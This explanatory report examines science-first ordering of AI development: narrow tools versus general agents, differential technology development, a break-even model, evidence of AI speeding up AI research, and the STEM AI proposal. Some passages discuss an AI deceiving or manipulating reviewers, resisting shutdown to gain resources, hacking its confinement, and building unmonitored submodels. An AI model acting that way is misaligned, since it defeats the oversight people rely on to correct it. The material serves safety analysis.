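# Steering AI development toward science first as a safety strategy

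## What it means to put science first

Science-first ordering is a proposal to develop artificial intelligence so that it greatly speeds up research before anyone builds general autonomous agents at or above human level. Its supporters want the medicines, materials and knowledge early, and the systems they consider most dangerous later or, in some versions, never. Whether the plan makes sense depends a good deal on what kind of system does the research.

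AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it solved this fifty-year-old problem (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). DeepMind then put protein structures from nearly every species with known sequences into a free public database, according to Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*. AlphaFold only predicts the structure, and a biologist decides which protein matters and what to do about it.

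The other system operates a computer. It reads the screen, clicks, types, opens files, sends messages, and does whatever office tasks its user gives it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists some tasks people would give such an assistant, from filling in a PDF form and booking flights to writing a thesis and proving a theorem. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.) Both systems could therefore serve science, and a research system, meaning any AI system people build to produce scientific results, might look like either.

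### Agency, generality and Aguirre's three properties

The computer-operating assistant has far more agency, which is the degree to which a system chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces agency to three factors: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the range of actions open to a system. The paper's example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Intelligence, as the paper defines it, includes both knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Developers can limit these factors separately by confining a system's knowledge to one field, reducing the actions available to it, or letting it plan only a short way ahead.

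Reducing a model's affordances to zero is hard, because even a model in a sealed test environment can influence the operators who read its output. An internet connection extends its reach much further than it may seem to because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

AI systems also differ in generality. A specialised system, which many authors call narrow AI, handles one domain or a few, and its developers have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can take on most cognitive tasks, including many it was not explicitly trained to do. ESSEC Metalab summarises a framework in which Google DeepMind's researchers grade performance from "emerging" to "superhuman" and separately classify systems as narrow or general, so a system can be both superhuman and narrow.

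For Aguirre, the practical difference between narrow and general systems is how predictable their abilities are. A top chess program plays moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess. The range of things a general-purpose model can do is uncertain. Training a system on a single, simple task doesn't guarantee that it will be narrow. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model acquired abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted, because predicting text well draws on many skills.

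A general agent is a general-purpose system that plans and acts on its own over many steps. Aguirre adds competence and reads the letters AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre draws these as three circles and places AGI where all three overlap at a high level. When the essay appeared in early 2025, only humans were in that region. Full AGI requires top expert performance or better at essentially every cognitive task, which no individual human achieves.

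An appendix to the essay provides a test for each property, with examples. The tests give roughly the following results for four kinds of system.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | strong | weak | depends on how well it drives |
| AlphaFold | weak | weak | strong |
| Chat model of GPT-4's generation | weak | strong | weak |
| General agent at expert level | strong | strong | strong |

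The entry for the car's intelligence is open because Aguirre asks only that a system match human experts at the tasks it does best, and a car that drove as well as a professional would pass. The chat model's low mark for autonomy is questionable because Aguirre's test also covers systems that someone can *easily make* autonomous, and developers can turn a language model into an agent with software that feeds its outputs back to it and connects it to tools. The models of 2023 and 2024 stayed passive largely because they were not competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. A more competent chat model therefore moves towards the centre of the diagram even if nobody sets out to build an agent. Aguirre acknowledges in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a highly general and capable system that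 people cannot easily make autonomous.

A system outside the overlap can still do harm. Aguirre compares such a system to a chainsaw and one inside the overlap to a pet tiger. The essay would place an expert virology system under closer scrutiny even if it were both narrow and passive.

### Three things that go by the same name

People use "science first" and similar phrases for three different programmes. Two of them leave out different properties in Aguirre's diagram, and the third keeps them all.

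The most familiar approach restricts AI systems to narrow domains. AlphaFold is the standard example, and Aguirre notes that it used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The argument for this approach is that science already has human scientists who would gladly use better instruments, so better nuclear physics, for example, does not require an artificial nuclear physicist. Aguirre accepts that cures for many diseases would arrive later than a full AGI might deliver them. Some systems would fall between narrow and general. A developer could use half of a fixed amount of computation for broad training and the other half for a small set of tasks, and get a system with superhuman skill in those tasks and near-human ability elsewhere. Any narrow-domain version of the plan has to settle how general such a hybrid can be before it stops counting as specialised.

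Another programme aims for an AI with broad knowledge that does not act. This non-agentic predictor answers questions with probabilities and is not trained to bring about outcomes. Bengio and colleagues call their version Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They argue that its probabilistic predictions can guide the design of experiments, so discovery would not need an agent trained by trial and reward. They say it could also check an AI agent's proposed actions, block the dangerous ones, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. But they warn that a bad actor could turn it into an agent by asking what to do to reach a goal and then feeding it the results of each step.

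Under the remaining programme, a company builds general agents and applies them to scientific problems. Companies often describe this programme in the same language as the others. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Scientific American that the goal had always been AI that could tackle important problems in science, and AlphaFold supports that claim. But DeepMind also set out from its founding to build AGI. Aguirre quotes its mission as "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", which puts general intelligence before science.

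This last programme may do a great deal for science, but it builds general agents rather than holding them back. A company directs an agent towards science through its instructions and choice of customers, and can redirect it in an afternoon without retraining. A general agent used only for cancer biology would still be a general agent. Research also requires planning, memory, tool use and recovery from errors, which autonomous assistants in other occupations need too. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research, a product from early 2025, carries out multi-step investigations on the internet. It was a research tool by name and by use, but Aguirre cites it as a strong move towards autonomous general agents.

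One can still defend pointing general agents at science on the grounds that it might bring vaccines sooner, or better methods for controlling AI. But that is a claim about how to use dangerous systems well once they exist, and it needs different evidence from a claim about which systems should exist first. Whether development is science-first depends on whether AI greatly speeds up research before general agents reach human level. The share of an AI company's effort that goes to science is weak evidence of when either will happen.

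Supporters of the narrow route and of the predictor also disagree about how long to wait. Aguirre would wait to build full AGI until humanity has the scientific understanding and the institutions to do so safely, and he accepts that humanity may then choose to build it. His essay proposes enforcing the wait through liability, licensing and limits on computing power. Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build agents regardless, and they designed their predictor partly as a guardrail for those agents.

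### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the order of inventions matters predates the current AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called it differential technological development. Bostrom argued that bans offer limited protection, because some country or company will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. For something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps their order, so Bostrom argued that they should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers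 could attack with it.

Bostrom applied the principle to AI in the opposite way from today's proposals. His 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. It argues that superintelligence would bring dangers, but humanity would have to face them eventually, and a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the gap between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

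Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, calls this passage remarkable in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) and suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as protective. Nielsen wonders whether the classification simply depends on what people fear most at the time, since nanotechnology worried more people in 2002 and AI worries more people now. Nielsen also disputes the reasoning, because a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. The same difficulty arises outside AI. A missile shield, for example, can also aid attack, because a country behind it can strike first with less fear of retaliation. Nielsen still treats vaccines and fire-resistant building materials as fairly clearly protective. Most of Nielsen's doubt concerns the long-run effects of new technologies, and research AI is one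 of those technologies.

Nielsen also finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, arguing that a lock is worth fitting even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Bans matter to science-first ordering because it involves both speeding up research systems and delaying general agents. The first is easier to win support for, but if general agents keep arriving on the same schedule, any extra time between the two has to come entirely from developing research systems sooner.

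Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), restated the principle in terms of relative timing, citing climate policy as the precedent. Governments supported low-emission technologies earlier than the market would have, and those technologies lowered the risk from others already in wide use. The paper names three kinds of technology to advance: defensive technologies, which protect against a harm; safety technologies, which make a risky technology less risky; and substitutes, which deliver similar benefits at lower risk. A journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, followed in 2024.

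These categories help to sort the claims made for research AI. A specialised system is a proposed substitute for a general agent, offering some of the same scientific benefit. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe would be a safety technology, and a vaccine that either system helped to design would be a defensive one. The substitute faces the hardest test, because it displaces general agents only if the people who would have built or bought them accept it instead. Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for the principle as a whole, that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. They judge that both conditions sometimes hold.

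### A forecast and a decision

"AI will automate science first" may be a prediction or a plan, and people easily confuse the two. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) draws the same distinction for the arrival of superintelligence. McAleese observes that most earlier research tried to predict the date as if it were fixed and inevitable, and much less of it asked which date would be *desirable*.

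The forecast is reasonable, at least for some sciences. AI systems learn well where people can define success clearly, as in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. In early 2025, Aguirre's candidate for a general-purpose system near expert level was OpenAI's o3 with added tools, and only for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. But o3 was a general-purpose model that happened to be strongest in those fields. If scientific skill arrives first in a system that is also becoming a general agent, the forecast will come true without anyone having postponed general agents.

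Deciding to put science first requires developers to decline to build or sell systems that they could have built, and to keep declining while competitors decide whether to do the same. Trends in benchmark scores cannot show whether developers will do this. The evidence has to come from what developers, customers and governments do when general agents are available and profitable. The case for putting science first also depends on whether delaying those agents would lower the risk at all.

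In December 2026, a decision to put science first would have to start from a market where the leading AI companies already sell general agents. The general-purpose models behind these agents also do research, and that year such models proved major open results in mathematics.

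## How the order of arrival could lower or raise the risk

The safety case for putting science first depends on three claims: research systems are less dangerous than equally useful general agents, they produce knowledge that makes later general agents safer, and the benefit of that knowledge outweighs the risk from speeding up general AI. The third claim can be false even if the first two are true, because a system that helps safety researchers a little and AI developers a lot could leave people less prepared than if nobody had built it.

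### Danger at a given level of usefulness

AlphaFold is very useful to biologists and cannot act on the world. An agent that worked out the same structures by running its own laboratory programme would need a budget, equipment and a long plan, and it could misuse all of them. This comparison looks easy, but AlphaFold answers only one kind of question. The comparison is harder for systems useful enough to do most of what people want general agents to do for science.

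Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects any AI powerful enough to endanger the world to behave as though it cares about outcomes. (Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI.) People want AIs that can bring about very specific results over long periods. Soares's scientific example is a piece of paper with a cancer cure printed on it. Very few possible futures contain that piece of paper, so a system has to keep correcting its course towards the result if it is to get there reliably despite failed experiments and other surprises. Soares argues that, judged by behaviour alone, a system that does this cares about the outcome.

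Soares also expects the system to care about the wrong outcomes. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things like ice cream. He thinks training would similarly leave an AI pursuing a strange collection of things that happened to go along with reward.

This argument applies most strongly to a system asked to deliver the cure from start to finish, and less to one that answers individual questions while people decide what to ask next. How far research can be divided in this way is an open question. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that AI systems' understanding develops faster than their power-seeking. If he is right, there could be a period in which research systems are very useful but not yet very dangerous.

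### Whether early science would make agents safer

Most science has no bearing on the safety of AI agents. Better batteries and most new drugs, for example, don't make an agent easier to control. The fairly small part that is relevant includes alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability, which studies the computations inside them. It also includes defences such as vaccines and secure software, which limit what a hostile agent could do. Speeding up science in general does little for safety unless these fields speed up too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, objects that a science-only system could not help with alignment.

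Alignment results are also hard to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but nobody has an equivalent test for the claim that a future agent will stay under control. Soares imagines regulators hearing from one team whose AI rarely says bad words, another whose tests show that its AI can't deceive people yet, and another that relies on its AIs to report each other's betrayals. He doubts that the regulators could tell a real solution from a fake one without a mature science of how AI minds work. Research systems could make this harder by producing proposals faster than anyone can assess them.

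Even sound knowledge about the systems researchers studied helps only if it also holds for the agents companies build later. Soares compares this to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town before giving him the country. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up, but that reveals little about what he will do with an army. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics passed a huge number of tests but fails near the speed of light.

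Science-first ordering would probably widen the gap between the systems safety researchers study and the ones they are preparing for, because for years the systems available to study would have less agency. McAleese notes that alignment researchers who experiment on the wrong architecture may get less relevant results, and that their work becomes more valuable as superintelligence gets closer and they can be more confident about which techniques it will use. By that reasoning, a year of safety work on protein models might do very little to make later agents safe. Researchers would learn more from a predictor that shared its underlying model with those agents, but progress on it would also do more to hasten their arrival.

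### A break-even model

Whether the gain in safety outweighs the speeding up of general AI depends on the rates involved. A small model, made for this report, illustrates the trade-off. Its inputs are not forecasts.

Suppose that general agents are due in T years. Steering research towards science adds d years of delay, measured in work at today's pace. It also multiplies the pace of safety work by a and the pace of general AI by b, because research systems help with both. General agents then arrive after (T + d)/b years. If one unit is the safety work that people do in a year at today's pace, the total before arrival is

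a(T + d)/b

Without steering, the total is T. Steering therefore helps only if

b < a(1 + d/T)

With T = 6 and d = 2, b has to stay below about 1.33 times a. The table gives the results for several values of a and b. Without steering, the results would be 6 years and 6 units.

| a | b | Years until general agents | Units of safety work | Against 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | better |
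| 1 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | worse |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8 | better |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | equal |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 | worse |

When a is 1 and b is 1.5, general agents arrive eight months before the original six years are up, because the faster pace of general AI more than cancels the two-year delay. When both are 1.5, general agents arrive just as early, but researchers have done a third more safety work than they would have in the original six years. Steering can therefore help even if it doesn't delay general agents, provided that safety work speeds up enough.

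The formula treats the delay as extra work, so a faster pace shortens it. A legal ban lasting two calendar years would not shrink, and the total would become a(T/b + d). With a = 1 and b = 1.5, that gives 6 units, so steering would break even.

Developers could also tie the delay to safety progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. Under such a rule, a higher b would not reduce the safety work done before each limit, as long as the milestones measured the right thing and every company waited. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss, which tracks how well a language model compresses text after its first stage of training, as one measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities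 for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but points out that loss does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without getting closer to a limit on loss.

The model treats every unit of safety work as equally valuable, although researchers may solve the easiest problems first and may learn the most in the last year before arrival. It fits eight units into 5.3 years without accounting for whether laws and institutions can change that quickly. It also holds a and b constant and ignores harm from the research systems themselves.

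Another omission is the risk people face while they wait. McAleese separates state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Two extra units of safety work would then lower it by about two points. McAleese estimated that state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids add only about 0.003 points a year, about 1/300 of what a year of research removes.

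Delaying AI would also leave time for other new technologies to cause a catastrophe. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers at about 8% this century, against 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would still favour waiting. But the risk isn't spread evenly, because each danger begins when someone builds the technology. Faster progress in biology could also give more people the means to cause a pandemic during the wait.

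### Technology coupling

Progress on one technology often makes another arrive sooner, an effect called technology coupling. Bostrom's example is whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a three-dimensional map, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a very powerful computer. This would require much better equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough. A sufficiently accurate emulation might keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person it copied, so some people would like it to arrive before other forms of human-level AI.

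Bostrom expects less accurate brain scans to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before faithful emulation arrives. Even earlier, brain research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's principles without copying any particular person. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or an AI designed from scratch, so people who funded emulation for safety could end up hastening the kind of AI they least wanted. Soares recommends emulation, which he calls uploading, as an alternative to building superintelligent AI, but acknowledges that it has its own dangers.

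Coupling differs a great deal between kinds of research system. Building a better protein predictor teaches some general lessons about training networks, but it gives an office assistant few new abilities. Making a general-purpose model better at chemistry may also bring agents closer, since both rely on planning and tool use. A supporter of science-first ordering can answer Bostrom's example by choosing weakly coupled systems and keeping even those away from AI research, since a research system that works on AI speeds up general AI directly.

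### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. Its judgement also improved. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions, and Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

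However, the share of the work Claude does doesn't measure how much it speeds up that work. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks and people were still the bottleneck on the rest, models might improve hardly any faster.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses pace more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

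The factor of two is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The gains may also be smaller on messy work that can't be graded automatically. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

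People also disagree about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR tentatively estimated about 80%, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

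Adding AI's estimated share of the increase to a starting pace of 1 gives b for the break-even model. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, b is 1.8. With T at 6 and d at 2, safety work would then have to speed up by at least 35% for steering to break even. If AI accounts for half of the increase, b is 1.5 and safety work would have to speed up by only about 13%.

That exercise probably overstates the b that matters for the plan, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas b compares a future with steering to one without it. Anthropic already uses Claude for AI research and would presumably continue, so much of the measured speed-up belongs in T. The figures are better evidence of what capable research systems can do for AI development when their owners use them for it.

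The effect could still grow, since METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

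People also disagree about how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times faster would be enough.

Evidence on a, the pace of safety work, is much thinner. KSL reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing power used for research that AI carried out. These figures measure effort, and a company can double its spending on safety without learning twice as much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper that proposes better metrics, warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more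 than safety. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the available evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research. METR has since supplied better evidence on the pace of capabilities, but none of these sources gives a comparable estimate for safety.

### Capabilities from alignment research

The break-even model lets a and b vary separately, but Soares thinks they rise together. He predicts that if researchers could see in detail how a language model works, they would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Untangling it might let them aim the model at what people want, but it would also make the model more capable, because a tangled system is inefficient and its parts interfere with each other. Soares guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before the first big gains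 in alignment, since inefficiencies are easier to spot than misdirected goals. He also expects AIs to contribute to capabilities research long before they can contribute to alignment research.

Soares no longer thinks it feasible to finish the alignment work before the capabilities arrive, because someone nearby could use each new insight to build a more powerful AI, and alignment would always be catching up. He would rather people stopped entirely and found another route to a good future than paused to do more alignment research. Science-first ordering is closer to the pause, because it depends on doing useful safety work while research systems improve.

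The coupling alone doesn't defeat the plan, though. If alignment research raised a and b by the same proportion, the two would cancel in the formula and steering would still gain the d units from the delay. Soares's argument requires b to rise proportionally more than a, and by enough to cancel that gain. He gives reasons to expect this, but no measurement. Anthropic's accounts show that the overlap exists, since the company needed a rule for computing power that advanced safety and capability equally, and counted it all as capability.

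A commenter on Soares's essay disputes that control can come first. The commenter says the Wright brothers spent their time making better gliders, found that much of the accepted aerodynamic data was wrong, and collected their own. This challenges a popular account in which they succeeded because they worked out how to steer an aeroplane while their rivals were fitting engines and crashing. In the commenter's version, the brothers solved control quickly once they had a glider capable enough to practise on. By analogy, alignment researchers need capable AI systems to study, and a rule that held back all capabilities until alignment was finished would hold back alignment too.

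The commenter's history also gives some support to science-first ordering. The Wrights learned to control a glider before they added an engine, and a capable research system with little agency would give alignment researchers something similar to practise on. But people can build another glider after a crash, while Soares worries about the first attempt with an AI powerful enough to prevent a second.

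### The overhang argument

An overhang is a stock of unused capability, tools or hardware that a later system can exploit immediately. Suppose developers hold back agents for several years while they build excellent systems for forecasting, planning and designing experiments. The first agents to arrive afterwards could use all of them. If agents had developed alongside these tools, the early ones would have been poor planners with a weak grasp of the world, and their failures would have been small enough to learn from. A late agent could skip that stage by using the tools to do what it could not do itself.

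Both people and AI agents gain from better tools, but some improvements help agents much more. For example, people gain little when a planning system improves from slightly below human level to human level, because they can already plan that well, but an agent that can't plan on its own gains a lot. One possible conclusion is that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on tools, the reverse of science-first ordering.

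Hardware can accumulate in the same way. McAleese argues that if chips keep getting cheaper while superintelligence is delayed, more organisations will be able to afford to build it. Small teams may have no safety staff and are harder for inspectors to find, and having more developers makes racing and failed coordination more likely. In the worst case, anyone could build it on a personal computer. McAleese prefers to slow hardware as well, which would delay superintelligence without increasing the number of organisations able to build it. Letting large companies buy enough hardware to stay ahead would also limit the number of developers, but it would leave less time for alignment research.

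The overhang argument depends heavily on which tools people build and who controls access to them. A general planner would help an agent with almost anything it tried to do, while a database of protein structures would help it mainly with biology, and people would have had years to use the same database for vaccines. The operator of a planning service can also refuse requests from agents or shut the service down, but nobody can recall a database that millions of people have copied. The argument is therefore stronger against a broad predictor than against a set of specialised instruments, and stronger against open release than against controlled use.

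This argument also assumes that agents have yet to arrive, but they have been in use for some time. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Developers who turned towards science now would begin with records of how real agents misbehave, which a strict science-first programme begun a decade earlier would not have produced.

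## Keeping a system narrow by training it only on science

AlphaFold answers one kind of question, which limits both the harm it can do and the science it can help with. Under a much broader proposal called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), one model could work on any abstract technical problem but would know as little as possible about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the idea in about two pages and evaluates it by the same four criteria as the other ten.

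Developers would train the model only on problems in abstract science, engineering and mathematics, leaving out most of what an ordinary language model learns from, such as conversations, news and fiction. They would then use transparency tools (interpretability methods) to make sure that the model was not considering anything beyond those subjects. Hubinger calls the permitted subjects the model's sandbox. This sandbox limits what the model thinks about, unlike the more common kind, a sealed computer environment that limits what a program can reach.

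The plan needs both steps. Filtering the data makes it hard for the model to learn about people, and the inspection is meant to catch a model that has inferred something about them anyway, perhaps from how people phrased the problems.

### Why ignorance of people might help

The argument for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). The paper defines human models as the parts of an AI system that represent what people want, approve of or do. It distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge a result, such as approving a design because it looks good. An AI trained on human judgements learns what wins approval, which isn't always what people want.

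Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers test it on invented city data, then on stranger cases, and each time it returns a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and metrics. If the AI knows only about transit, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have designed part of the plan to impress them. In that case, the engineers have lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. Studying past papers for a test creates the same problem, because as the student's score rises, it becomes a less reliable measure of how well they know the subject.

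To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of an AI's plans are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved plan has a 93% chance of being good (0.54/0.58). If the AI knows how to please the reviewers and they approve 60% of its bad plans, the chance falls to 69% (0.54/0.78), even though the plans are no worse on average.

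Reviewers lose some independence even when the AI has no model of them. Each time they reject a flawed design and engineers modify the system, this selects for versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than that from an AI that models its reviewers, because it acts only between versions, while such an AI can optimise for their approval every time it runs.

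Deliberate deception is also easier for an AI that understands people. To hide its intentions or manipulate its operators, a system has to anticipate what they will notice and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant think that only a small design change separates a system with accurate models of people from one that uses those models to manipulate them. Programming errors could also be worse. If developers accidentally built an AI that pursued some objective without limit, they would be better off if the objective were solving puzzles than if it were closely tied to human welfare. A reversed sign in a welfare objective could make the system work towards what people want least.

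The protection is weaker against attacks that need little psychology. A model trained on computer science might find a flaw in the program that checks its proofs, or in the software that confines it, without knowing anything about the programmers. Kumar and Garrabrant say that hacking is easier with a good psychological model, but a system could still do some hacking without one.

They also doubt how fully information about people can be excluded. A transit system is for people to use, so a description of the task includes some information about them, and even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. Scientific literature probably falls between the two. Scientists write to persuade other people, and much of medicine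 concerns human behaviour. Hubinger counts cures for major illnesses among the things a STEM AI could deliver, which is more plausible for designing a drug than for predicting whether patients will keep taking it.

Someone also has to turn human goals into precise technical tasks without help from a system that understands those goals. Written objectives usually leave out things people care about, which is one reason developers train models on human feedback. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They conclude that designers should choose early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all.

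### Hubinger's four tests

A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a model that really did pursue it. Hubinger thinks STEM AI probably fails this test. More computing power and not being switched off both help with almost any technical problem, so the best possible problem-solver would have reasons to seek both and would come into conflict with people. But real training may never produce that ideal problem-solver, and a STEM AI could still be safe overall if its developers kept such motives from developing.

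Whether they could is a matter of inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective rather than some other goal that happened to score well. The sandbox is supposed to help because a model that never considers people can't plan against them. But Hubinger points out that a model that considers only technical matters could still create another model, which might consider anything. For example, if engineers asked a STEM AI for a better way to forecast the load on a power grid, it might design a learning program that trains on whatever data it can get. Designing the program is an ordinary engineering problem, so researchers inspecting the STEM AI might see nothing outside the sandbox, even though the program could learn a lot about the people who use the electricity.

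Every approach in Hubinger's survey has trouble extending its safety guarantees to models that the original model creates, but he considers the problem especially serious for STEM AI. He sees two possible responses. Developers could try to stop the model from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective, which researchers call mesa-optimisation. Or they could allow such searches but require them to be myopic, meaning that the model chooses each output by a fixed standard without considering the output's effects.

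Preventing all internal search could remove much of the ability that made the system worth building, because finding a proof or a useful molecule usually involves searching through possibilities. Myopia looks more compatible with research, at least for problems with a fixed standard, such as whether a proof is valid. Hubinger hopes that either condition would be easier to enforce in a system without models of humans, since a model that represents agents is more likely to become an agent itself. He does not settle which response is right.

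Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system this way without losing that lead. Hubinger gives no firm answer. In 2020, machine learning had produced results in theorem proving and protein folding, but it was unclear how well the methods would scale on harder technical problems compared with language or robotics. The general-purpose models that proved major mathematical results in 2026 had learned from a great deal of human text. This is some evidence that excluding such text is a disadvantage, though it doesn't show what a STEM AI could do with equal computing power.

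A proposal is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for, and Hubinger calls this one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI. A STEM AI couldn't manage a company or answer its customers. But he thinks its work on purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. People who mainly want those gains might accept a STEM AI as a substitute. Its owners might also gain enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI, if they chose to.

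### The objection that it cannot do alignment work

People may want their first advanced AI to help them align the next one. A STEM AI would be poor at this, because it would advance technology without improving anyone's understanding of alignment. According to Hubinger, it is the only one of the eleven designs that can't do alignment work at all. Its safety depends on not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align AI systems with them. To get its help with alignment, developers would have to give it the knowledge they had withheld, and they would lose the safety that withholding it provided.

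A system trained only on science could produce technology, such as better chips, that makes advanced AI much easier to build. More people could then build general agents, and those agents would be no more likely to be aligned. Hubinger describes the result as a vulnerable world, Bostrom's term for a world whose technology makes catastrophe likely unless its institutions change.

In the break-even model from the previous section, a STEM AI would raise b, the pace of general AI, and leave a, the pace of safety work, close to 1. In that section's example, speeding up general AI by only a third would then cancel the benefit of the two-year delay.

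As a partial remedy, Hubinger suggests focusing the system on technology that might help with alignment, such as whole brain emulation. He is quite unsure whether this would be possible or would help, and brain research could also speed up neuromorphic AI.

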